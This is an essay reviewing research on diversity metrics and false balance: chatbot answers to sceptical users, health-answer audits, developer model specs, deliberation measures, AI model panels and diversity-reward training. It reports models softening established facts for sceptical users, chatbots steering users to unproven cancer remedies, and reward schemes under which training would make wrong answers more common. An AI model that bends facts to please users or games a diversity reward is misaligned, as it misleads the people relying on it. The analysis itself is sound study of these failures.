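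The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variance in the combined measure of agreement. It wasn't significant on one of the measure's three questions, which asked how many of 20 further economists would agree. Still, the dissent didn't have to be forceful to have an effect. The economist who spoke for the 4% opposed to the statement on surge pricing for taxis called it "probably a good policy" that would leave some people worse off.

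Koehler had found a similar pattern with film reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Those who also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst distinguished less sharply between widely praised films and mediocre ones. The effect was about a third of a standard deviation in two experiments, and 0.59 standard deviations in another where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it. This is a reason to expect more distortion from ordinary prose, including a chatbot's answer, because readers may pay more attention to the arguments than to a figure about expert opinion.

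He suggests several explanations without choosing among them. People may not sufficiently discount a comment that was picked because it disagrees. Two opposing comments may make them think of two camps and lean towards assuming an even split. Or the disagreement itself may make them feel unsure.

Other experiments that Koehler reviews had mixed results. Readers of balanced newspaper articles on vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts than readers of one-sided articles did. In a study of climate coverage, adding a disagreeing scientist had no reliable effect. In a third experiment, pairs of conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty about one scientific issue but lowered it about another.

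Koehler's participants needed to know how divided the panel was, which a diversity metric would not capture. The panel's answers had an effective number of 1.34 on the carbon tax and nearly 3 on the minimum wage. Showing one comment from each side gives 2 in both cases, so the format makes the near-consensus on the carbon tax look more divided than it is and the split on the minimum wage look less divided.

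### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy is what Dunwoody called weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the journalist describes the competing views and says where most experts stand. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that this can reduce the uncertainty readers feel after seeing conflicting claims.

Imundo and Rapp reported a stronger result in 2022, from three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when they read the consensus view alongside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But people who then read a statement of the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, the researchers think such a statement lets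 journalists include fringe voices without turning consensus ideas into "controversial issues".

This seems to conflict with Koehler, whose participants had exact percentages and were still misled. The comparison groups may explain the difference. Everyone in Koehler's experiment saw the percentages, so he measured what clashing comments do to readers who also see the percentages. A statement of the evidence could undo much of the harm and still leave readers less sure of the consensus than if they had never seen the clashing comments. The form of the statement may matter too. A table of percentages is drier than a paragraph stating that experts agree, and Koehler cites a study of vaccine beliefs in which figures worked better beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. The order of presentation probably doesn't explain the difference, because showing the percentages before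 rather than after the comments didn't significantly change perceived agreement in his experiment.

For broadcast debates, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe two further options. A producer can invite more defenders of the consensus than deniers, or warn the audience about false balance before the debate starts. The first option would lower a diversity score based on entropy, from 0.693 nats for one defender and one denier to 0.562 for three defenders and one denier. The warning would not change the score.

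If a metric only counts the positions in a chatbot's answer, stating the evidence doesn't raise the score, so a developer who trains on that score has no reason to keep the evidence in the answer.

### Chatbots and sceptical users

A chatbot might produce false balance for a reason newspapers don't have. Models tend to agree with their users, so a user who doubts the consensus might get a more evenly divided answer than one who doesn't.

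*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) with questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. In some, the user asked about an established fact. In others, the user asserted a common myth that the model ought to correct. Cheon kept the question the same while varying the user's attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The paper reports 135,000 responses in total, although the design it describes would produce 202,500.

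In single exchanges, none of the models resorted to false balance. A judging model that scored false balance from 0 to 3 gave scores near zero whatever the user's attitude. Cheon also counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as comparable. On climate, the rate of assertive phrases in Llama's answers almost tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, when the user was strongly sceptical, while the rates of hedging and two-sided phrases stayed about the same. Another judge, shown matched pairs of Llama's answers, picked the answer to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time. Qwen became moderately more assertive but softer in tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

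Mistral's steadiness may be an accident, arising because its internal states barely reflect the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from each model's internal states whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon also tested whether these internal states cause the behaviour, but only in Llama, and the result was inconclusive.

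Cheon ran five-turn conversations about climate in which the user moved from doubt to a conspiracy theory. Llama's average assertiveness barely changed, but only because it stated established facts less firmly (down 0.38) and corrected myths more firmly (up 0.50), which nearly cancelled out. On a few questions it went from the firmest possible answer to the weakest. Qwen's average assertiveness fell by 0.22, while Mistral's rose. Cheon cautions that the conversations covered only a modest number of questions, so they are better evidence that single-exchange tests can mislead than of how much assertiveness models lose.

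The other concerns vaccines. Scepticism made Llama's corrections of climate myths more assertive but its corrections of vaccine myths less so, and the rate of assertive phrases in the vaccine corrections fell by 0.050. Across all its vaccine answers, an index that adds hedging and false balance and subtracts assertion rose by only about 0.005 with each step towards scepticism. Qwen didn't show this reversal. A model can also state a fact less firmly without suggesting that its denial is just as credible, so the finding is a warning about one small model but doesn't show false balance.

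A model that gave way to sceptics would score well on some diversity metrics. If it told neutral users that vaccines don't cause autism and sceptical users that the question was open, its pooled answers would have higher entropy than those of a model that told everyone the same thing, but only because its answer depended on who was asking.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested larger models from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each responded to eleven vaccine myths under two framings of the user, one of them as a convinced believer. All three models rejected every myth, and medical experts rated the answers as highly accurate. But the answers to the believer were harder to read, so a firm rebuttal may be least accessible to the people it is meant for. Well-known myths are also easier for models to reject, because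 rebuttals of them are common online.

### The audit of health answers

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues reported much worse results in the medical journal BMJ Open. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm.

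The raters looked for false balance, among other faults. Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, quotes the paper's description of "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information". But the ratings also covered accuracy and completeness, so the headline figure of one half does not measure how often answers showed false balance.

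In the clearest example, HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* reports that chatbots often described alternatives to chemotherapy as unproven, then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets anyway. Some directed users to clinics that offered them. The researchers called this false balance. It is milder than the false balance in the newspapers because the answers did mention the evidence, but a user who then reads a list of treatments and where to get them may give that caveat little weight.

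Half of the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open-ended, typically asking for a list. By Ticong's figures, 40 of the 125 answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 9 of the 125 answers to closed questions. Asking for a list means asking for several different answers, which a diversity metric also rewards. Each unproven remedy would raise a count of distinct answers as much as a sound one. However, the audit can't show that asking for a list caused the bad answers, because the open-ended and closed questions were also about different things.

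The rate of problems also varied by subject. According to epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), raters found problems in 22% of the answers on vaccines and 26% of those on cancer. The overall rate implies a figure of about 67% for the other three subjects combined. This may be because health agencies have spent years publishing rebuttals of vaccine and cancer myths, while much of what people read about supplements and stem cell treatments comes from the businesses that sell them.

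These figures probably overstate how often ordinary users get bad answers. The researchers wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that real questions are not always adversarial. The models were also old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. None of the models in these three studies came out in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often the current leading models present settled questions as open.

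### What developers ask of their models

Developers have published rules on when a model should give several sides. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to describe significant viewpoints fairly, explain how much support each one has, and give each attention in proportion to that support. This is close to weight-of-evidence reporting. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on genuinely contested questions. It warns against false balance and says that where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome the answer.

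Both documents therefore depend on a prior judgement about which questions are open, the problem philosophers of education have argued over. Under both, a high diversity score is also the wrong target for a set that mixes open and settled questions. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are open, like the one about car-free streets, and half are settled, like the one about vaccines and autism, with two positions in circulation for each. A model that follows the rules gives both positions equal space on the open questions and states only the supported one on the settled questions, so its effective number of positions averages 1.5. A model that balances everything averages 2. The benchmark would rank the second model higher because it broke the rule on every settled question.

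Anthropic also tests its models for political even-handedness. The evaluation it published in November 2025 asks a model to do the same task from two opposing political positions, such as writing an essay in favour of each, and checks whether it helps equally well with both. It separately measures how often the model acknowledges opposing arguments and how often it refuses. On a question about values, a model that writes a good essay for one side and a weak one for the other is biased, and a metric that compares the two essays will detect it.

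But a model can help both sides equally even when the evidence supports only one. If someone added a pair of requests about vaccines and autism, a model could get full marks for even-handedness by arguing both sides equally well. That might be acceptable in a debating exercise the user had knowingly asked for, but it would be false balance in reply to a parent who wants to know whether the vaccine is safe. The measure of opposing arguments has a similar weakness, since an answer to that parent would score better if it acknowledged a case against the consensus, however weak that case was. The weak negative correlation between perceived neutrality and coverage in OvertonBench suggests that even-handedness also doesn't guarantee that a response represents people's views. A developer who wanted to use the test on factual questions would have to reverse the expected result for the settled ones,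 so that a model lost marks for making the unsupported side look as strong as the other.

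## Diversity and dissent in deliberation

Tests of even-handedness compare finished answers. In a deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly on whether to close more streets to cars, people exchange reasons before they decide and can change their views. Different opinions at the start can help a group decide well, but if those opinions are just as far apart at the end, the discussion may have achieved little. The same diversity score therefore means different things before and after a discussion.

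### Different views at the start

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether initial disagreement helps a group even when every member is wrong. Groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. The group's combined information showed that one candidate was clearly the best, but each member had only part of it, and that part usually favoured someone else, so members had to pool what they knew to find the right answer.

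| Members' first choices | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different, and all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different, with one correct | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Mistaken dissent helped mainly because it kept people talking. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information instead of 54%.

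Once a group had some dissent, a higher diversity score brought no benefit. Groups chose correctly in 20 of 46 cases when two members agreed against a third, and in 18 of 42 when all three had different first choices, although the effective number of first choices is 1.89 in the first case and 3 in the second. Having a member who was right more than doubled the success rate, but entropy does not measure whether anyone is right.

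### Spread before and after discussion

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) measures the spread of people's positions instead of the wording of their arguments. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a set of statements about the topic, typically 20 to 40, and rank a smaller set of policies. Each participant's standardised answers form a list of numbers, which is used in place of an embedding. The metric is the mean pairwise distance between these lists, so restating a view in new words does not raise the score.

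Flechtner compared data from 407 participants in twelve citizens' assemblies with groups of five AI agents that discussed the same topics for two rounds. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some AI groups got only a basic instruction to deliberate, while others also got an explanation of what good deliberation involves.

| Group | Spread before | Spread after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
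| People | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| AI agents, basic instruction | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |
| AI agents, fuller instruction | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |

The AI groups started with about a third as much spread as the human groups. The design explains some of this, because in nine of the eleven set-ups the five agents were copies of one model, with the same instructions and a temperature of zero. But groups that drew each agent from a different model family still started with a spread of only about 9.5.

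People moved closer together and the agents moved slightly apart, so an evaluator who rewarded an increase in spread would rank the AI groups above the citizens' assemblies and penalise some successful discussions. For example, if two camps of residents find that both would accept closing streets to cars outside delivery hours, their rankings of the policies become more alike and the spread falls.

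A fall in the spread of views doesn't prove that deliberation succeeded either, because views also converge when people give in to a loud neighbour. To tell persuasion from pressure, an evaluator needs to know how people's conclusions relate to their reasons.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) propose the goal of meta-consensus, which is agreement on what the dispute is about. People can reach it and still come to different conclusions. It can take three forms, in which people accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that their opponents' beliefs are credible, or that a certain set of options is the right one to choose from.

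Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group put the community's needs first and wanted to keep the road. A second put the environment first and wanted to close it. A third also put the environment first, but wanted to keep the road because they thought tourism would win the forest more supporters. A tally of conclusions would count the first and third groups as agreeing, although they disagreed about which value mattered most. All three groups still accepted that both values were legitimate.

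When a citizens' jury of twelve began discussing the road, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close it. Measured by entropy, diversity would probably have fallen, but five jurors still disagreed, and the jurors had become more aware that the interests of the community and the forest could be compatible.

Meta-consensus is also possible between people who reject each other's way of life. In Colorado, gay activists and fundamentalist Christians took part in a long series of meetings on HIV policy. Neither side changed its values, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit people with a range of moral perspectives. Each side also accepted measures it disliked, including moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men.

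The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which Flechtner takes from work by Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, turns this idea into a number. For each pair of participants, it compares two correlations. One, c, measures how similarly they rate the statements about the topic, and the other, p, how similarly they rank the policies. With N pairs,

DRI = 1 − (2 / N) Σ |c − p|

A pair should agree or disagree on the policies (p) to the same degree as on the considerations (c). If two residents have c = 0.6 and p = 0.1, their index is 0. If discussion raises p to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two firm opponents with c = −0.5 and p = −0.5 have the maximum index of 1, because their reasons account for their disagreement.

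The index rose by an average of about 0.099 in the human assemblies and by about 0.029 in the AI groups with the fuller instruction. The 95% confidence interval for these AI groups' gain over agents that only took the survey twice just includes zero. The agents did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but their index fell on more contested topics, such as begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. Yet on an automatic measure of how respectful and well justified the discussions were, the agents scored 2.94 out of 4 and a group of human participants scored 2.98.

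Flechtner also tried to add the missing diversity by giving each agent in 60 further discussions a persona based on one of five clusters of real participants. This raised the starting spread from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. The agents came to agree more on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas people had moved further on the policies. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, but it is a clear case of a diversity metric rising sharply without the improvement in deliberation that the diversity was meant to bring.

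The DRI doesn't favour dissent for its own sake. Adding an agent that reversed all of an average member's ratings and rankings would raise the index slightly, but adding an exact copy of that member would raise it by the same amount. The index also doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a group who all believed that vaccines cause autism, and ranked vaccination policies accordingly, could get a perfect score.

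Dryzek and Niemeyer say that a meta-consensus should exclude some positions, including "crackpot science", but they don't give a test for recognising it, and one of their own examples shows why a test is necessary. They suggest that residents' experience of illness near a source of pollution could be as valid as epidemiological studies that fail to confirm it. A parent who blames a vaccine for her child's autism could make the same argument. The vaccine studies were large, so the cases differ if the pollution studies were too small to detect the harm, but an evaluator has to examine the studies to know.

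### The Habermas Machine

Some AI systems aim to reduce disagreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group, usually five people, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statements. The members vote on those statements and criticise the one that wins, and the system then writes a revised version.

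Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so an 80% to 20% split scores 60 points and an even split scores 0. Agreement rose after discussions with the machine but not when people only exchanged opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the round of criticism, the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight. The statements could therefore become more diverse while the participants' opinions became less so, and anyone reporting that the process "increased diversity" would have to specify which of the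 two they had measured.

Giving the minority extra weight is easy to defend on a question like the voting age, where a majority could otherwise overlook people with a stake, but on a settled question it would be false balance. The agreement score rewards convergence on either side, which is the opposite fault from entropy's. If three of five people believed that vaccines cause autism and then persuaded a fourth, the score would rise from 20 to 60. Tessler and colleagues used questions about public policy, so this problem mostly doesn't affect their results.

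Flechtner objects that people may have approved of a skilfully worded statement without working through their differences. That would explain their preference for the machine's statements better than it would explain the change in their own positions. But the change alone doesn't show why people changed their positions. Measuring the DRI before and after, as Flechtner suggests, would help to find out.

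### Selecting opinions from a large group

Large online consultations collect hundreds of opinions, and organisers have to pick a few to show participants or officials. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, score these selections partly by two diversity metrics. Both depend on the distance between two opinions, d, which is the share of participants who approve of one but not the other. Unlike embedding distance, d is large between a claim and its denial, because different people approve of them.

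The coverage gap finds the unselected opinion that the selection represents worst. If S is the selection, s is an opinion in it and o is an opinion left out,

Coverage gap = max over o of (min over s of d(o, s))

A smaller gap is better. Redundancy is the share of the selection that repeats something already in it. If three of five selected opinions are near-duplicates, two of them repeat the other, so redundancy is 0.4.

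Hafid and colleagues tested several selection methods on Americans' opinions about protest. On the controversial questions, choosing the most popular opinions usually left the largest coverage gap. Choosing opinions to minimise the gap did best on both diversity metrics, as expected, but didn't guarantee large groups any representation. A method that combined diversity with proportional representation gave the best compromise for small selections.

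The coverage gap can reward an organiser for including claims that hardly anyone supports. Suppose 210 of 300 participants approve the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, and the other 90 approve the statement that they do. One of those 90 also writes that vaccines contain tracking chips, and nobody else approves that statement.

| Selected opinions | Coverage gap |
|---|---|
| No link to autism | 1 |
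| No link, and a link | 0.30 |
| No link, a link, and tracking chips | 0 |

Including each false claim improves the score. The gap depends on the worst-represented opinion, however few people approve of it, so one participant can force a choice between accepting a worse score and including a baseless claim. Measuring redundancy doesn't prevent this, because claims with such different supporters aren't duplicates.

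Proportional representation removes part of the problem. One such rule, justified representation, applies to any group that shares an approved opinion and makes up at least 1/k of the participants, where k is the number of places. The selection must include something that at least one member of the group approves of. With five places, the threshold is 60 people, so the rule doesn't protect the one person's claim about tracking chips, but it does protect the 90 people who believe in a link to autism. This is appropriate when summarizing what participants think, but not when summarizing the evidence.

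### Devil's advocates

An organiser whose group agrees too easily can ask someone to argue the other side. The Catholic Church did this from 1587, when it introduced a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent.

Nemeth describes the design in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and one member disagreed with the rest. In one condition, she appeared to be giving her own opinion. In the other three, the group knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. In one of these, the group knew that she actually agreed with what she was arguing, in another they knew that she disagreed, and in the third they didn't know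 what she thought. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

Only the apparently sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference, including the one who the group knew believed her own arguments. In an earlier experiment on compensation for an injury, sincere dissent led people to consider both sides, while a devil's advocate led them to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

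The dissenter worked for the experimenters in every condition, including the "sincere" one, and typed the same comments from a script. A metric that scores what a group says would therefore have given her comments identical scores in all four conditions, even though the benefit depended on what the others believed about her.

Later results partly agree. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in which real differences of opinion did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their favoured choice. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups that already disagreed were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action if they also had a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt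 and colleagues also cite reviews in which devil's advocacy and similar techniques improved group decisions, though they note that the structure the techniques impose may explain the improvement. Assigned dissent is probably less effective than real dissent, but it can still help.

An AI agent told to disagree resembles a person assigned to play devil's advocate. If people know about the instruction, they may discount what the agent writes or use it to practice defending their own view. Hiding the instruction might restore some of the benefit of real dissent, but it would deceive them. So a label such as "possible objections to check" guards against false doubt but may also make readers think less hard about the objections.

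The experiment with job candidates suggests a way around this. Disagreement helped those groups largely by bringing more information into the discussion, and a fact nobody else had mentioned is useful whatever people think of its source. An agent told to look for overlooked evidence may do more good than one told to take the opposite side. Experiments on people's reactions to sincerity can't establish how AI agents respond to one another's assigned dissent.

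### Panels of AI models

Another way to get different views is to ask several models. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models from ten families to interpret fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases. They chose this task because therapists can defend more than one reading of the same case. Each model worked alone, and the researchers calculated the Vendi score of each set of interpretations from their embeddings.

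The sixteen models had an average score of 1.69, equivalent to fewer than two distinct readings. Sixteen answers from a single model averaged 1.43. The single model's prompts listed the possible therapeutic approaches in varying orders, which may have made its answers more varied and so narrowed the gap. Even so, using sixteen models added little variety compared with resampling one.

These scores probably understate how many different readings there were, because all the texts discussed the same case in the same format and at a similar length. Schaeffer and colleagues raised a similar objection to the hivemind study. Without scores for sixteen human therapists, nobody can say whether 1.69 is unusually low. The models' stated approaches are better evidence of convergence, since about 69% of the models in a typical run named the same one.

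The score was also no higher where disagreement was most appropriate. Cases written to allow several readings averaged 1.675, slightly below the 1.695 for cases written so that a shared approach would misread them. Scores varied more by clinical problem, from 1.63 for trauma to 1.77 for depression. Vega-Barbas and colleagues point out that nobody had independently checked which cases were open to several readings, so the labels may be wrong rather than the score.

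They also measured each model's dissent, defined as 1 minus its average similarity to the rest of the panel. At first, some of the highest dissent scores came from broken outputs, such as a single repeated character or text in the wrong language. Removing 78 faulty texts out of 7,160 eliminated about 92% of the variation in dissent that neither the model nor the case explained. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most divergent model in a tenth of the runs before the removal and in only one of 450 afterwards.

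Even among sound answers, which model was the outlier depended on the other models in the panel. GPT-4o was the most divergent model in 67% of runs with an earlier panel of three, but in only 20% of runs with a panel of sixteen. A clinician who saw its answer flagged as the dissenting opinion might think the answer reflected something unusual about the patient, when a different panel would have made another model the dissenter.

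The models in that study never saw one another's answers. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss ideas and write research proposals together, then measured how much the proposals from separate sessions differed. Groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 4.65, compared with 8.08 for groups of junior researcher personas with no leader. A judging model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

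Larger groups added little diversity. Going from three agents to seven reduced the Vendi score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having agents write down ideas separately before the discussion gave them more varied ideas to start with, and splitting them into subgroups kept them criticising one another for longer.

Within a session, the agents' ideas spread out over successive rounds while the group settled on a general direction. Flechtner's agents also drifted apart slightly, apparently for a similar reason, since the transcripts show them usually elaborating different parts of a shared position. Spread can therefore increase during a discussion because agents add detail, even if none of them disagree. A measure taken within a single session would miss the lack of variety between sessions, which the researchers call diversity collapse.

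Chen and colleagues accept that low diversity is appropriate for some tasks and warn that forcing agents to vary may produce false claims. They include both policy and physics among these tasks, partly because the agents' answers varied little in both. This reasoning is doubtful, since similar training may lead models to give similar answers about car-free streets even though residents have good reasons to disagree.

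Neither study's diversity scores can distinguish a useful dissenter from a mistaken one. A model that notices a missed sign of trauma and a model that invents one could be equally far from the rest of the panel. Chen and colleagues scored the quality of proposals separately, but the judge was DeepSeek-V3, the same model that most of their agents ran on, so it may miss the same things the agents miss. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could identify the correct dissenters only because the researchers had written the candidates' profiles. The designer of a medical panel could test it on past cases with known outcomes and count how often the outlier was right. She would have to repeat the test whenever she changed a model, since the change could make a different model the outlier.

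## What happens when systems are rewarded for diversity

The fourth premise of the argument against diversity metrics is that systems will give wrong or unsupported answers if developers select or train them on diversity scores. In the mathematics experiments, models padded their solutions to earn a diversity reward, which gives the premise some support. The most direct evidence about false answers, however, comes from prompting.

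### Asking for different answers

Jain and colleagues gave 344 prompts to five models and collected five responses per prompt with each of several methods. The simplest method was to change the temperature. Another was to make a general request, either for five different responses at once or repeatedly for a different one. In the task-specific version, the model first sorted the prompt into one of the taxonomy's eight categories and then received an instruction about what should vary. For a question with one correct answer, the instruction allowed only the wording to change.

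Fifty-three of the prompts had one correct answer, so a second or third answer had to be wrong. The table shows the average number of different answers among the five responses to each of these prompts.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature | 1.57 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Highest temperature | 2.38 | 1.28 | 2.68 |
| General request, all at once | 1.94 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
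| General request, one at a time | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Task-specific request, all at once | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Task-specific request, one at a time | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

Jain and colleagues summarise the result as about two different answers on average at higher temperatures and for general requests, compared with one for task-specific requests. All five models gave more different answers at the highest temperature than at the lowest. A developer who chose the temperature for GPT-4o or Gemini by the raw count of different answers would pick the highest, which produced the largest number of different wrong answers.

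The effect of a general request is less clear, because it can add wrong answers but doesn't do so reliably. The researchers made these requests at a middle temperature, where GPT-4o already gave 2.11 different answers and Gemini 2.55 without being asked for variety. Compared with those baselines, asking for variety barely changed GPT-4o's answers and made Gemini's more uniform. Claude gave more wrong answers when asked for answers one at a time than it did at its highest temperature. Mistral 7B went from 2.83 different answers to 3.83 when asked for five at once, but dropped to 1.15 when asked for them one at a time.

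A model can also give the same answer every time and be wrong. Fifty of the 53 questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. With ordinary sampling at the middle temperature, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time. With the task-specific request for five responses at once, it gave the same answer five times and was right 28% of the time. The difference could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about six points, but the instruction clearly didn't give GPT-4o knowledge it lacked. Gemini's accuracy rose from 27% to between 29% and 35% with task-specific requests.

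The difficulty of the questions also limits what the experiment can show about manufactured disagreement. Between GPT-4o's lowest and highest temperatures, the number of different answers rose from 1.57 to 2.38, while accuracy stayed at 37% to 38%. Most of the added variety must have come from swapping one wrong guess for another. Guessing about an obscure award is different from knowing Australia's capital and being asked to vary the answer.

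### When the model misjudges the question

The task-specific method relies on the model to classify the prompt, and the two small open models did this correctly only about half the time. That may be why Llama 3.1 8B still averaged 1.20 to 1.55 different answers to one-answer questions under task-specific instructions.

This kind of mistake could directly produce false balance. If a model classified "Do vaccines cause autism?" as a request for advice or opinions, it would then be instructed to give several responses, each with a different viewpoint. The instruction for encyclopaedia questions is also to give different perspectives, but it is safer because they must rest on credible references.

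Even so, quality fell on encyclopaedia questions when the models gave more perspectives. When Gemini was given the task-specific request for five responses at once, its number of different responses rose from 1.22 to 2.96, but its score on a checklist of what a good answer should contain fell from 4.32 to 3.49 out of 5. The responses may have left things out because all five had to fit into the space normally available for one, so the lower score doesn't show that the added perspectives were false.

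The same method worked as its designers intended on an open question. When asked whether cities should prioritise cars or public transit, all three commercial models gave answers favouring transit, and GPT-4o repeated one sentence word for word three times. With the task-specific request, GPT-4o also produced an argument for putting cars first in cities with scattered populations. Many residents hold that view for good reasons, so a pluralistic system should supply this kind of variety.

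### Listing answers with probabilities

In 2025, researchers at Northeastern, Stanford and West Virginia universities introduced verbalized sampling, a prompting method in which a model writes several answers and gives a probability for each. A system can then show the whole list or draw one answer from it. The researchers argued that human raters prefer familiar text, so post-training pushes a model towards the most typical answer when a user asks for only one. Asking for a distribution of answers lets the model reproduce more of the variety it learned before post-training. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did.

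The researchers found that accuracy on factual questions from SimpleQA was about the same as with other prompts. They checked whether the answer with the highest probability was correct, and whether any answer on the list was. Neither check penalises additional wrong answers. If a model is asked for Australia's capital and lists Canberra at 90%, Sydney at 8% and Melbourne at 2%, it passes both checks, although two of its three answers are wrong.

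Whether those two answers do any harm depends on how the list is used. A reader who sees all three answers with their probabilities learns that the model strongly favours Canberra, which is much like being told where the weight of evidence lies. A system that picks one answer at random according to those probabilities will be wrong a tenth of the time. A diversity metric that counts the answers and ignores their probabilities gives the list a score of three, the same as for three equally good names for a café.

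### Multiplying quality by diversity

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* proposed a training method called DARLING. It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. DARLING multiplies each quality score by the response's average distance from the rest of the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on human judgements measures this distance by meaning, which avoids rewarding the model for unusual word sequences.

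Multiplying quality by diversity should stop a model from earning reward with bad answers, since a response with zero quality earns nothing however unusual it is. But this works only if wrong answers score close to zero on quality. Suppose seven of eight responses say "Canberra" and one says "Sydney", and the reward model gives 1 to the correct answer and 0.6 to the wrong one because it is fluent. Each "Canberra" response differs from one of the seven others, so it earns 1 × 1/7, or 0.14, while "Sydney" differs from all seven and earns 0.6.

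Training would therefore make "Sydney" more common. As it spread, its distance from the group would shrink, and in a large group the two answers would earn the same reward when

1 − p = 0.6p

where p is the share of responses that say "Canberra". The solution is 0.625, so a model that had been right seven times in eight would end up wrong more than a third of the time.

Jain and colleagues tried a version of DARLING that accounts for the kind of task. GPT-4o judged whether responses differed in the way the taxonomy specifies. For questions with one correct answer, the researchers reversed the reward by multiplying quality by 1 minus the distance. In the example, "Canberra" would then earn 0.86 and "Sydney" nothing. But the reversal rewards agreement with the group even when the group is wrong. If seven responses said "Sydney", each would earn 0.51, and the lone "Canberra" would earn nothing.

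Llama 3.1 8B was trained on two sets of prompts, WildChat and UltraFeedback. The table shows the average number of different responses out of five at temperature 1.0.

| Training | One-answer questions, WildChat | One-answer questions, UltraFeedback | Advice and opinions, WildChat | Advice and opinions, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Quality reward only | 4.00 | 3.94 | 1.36 | 1.51 |
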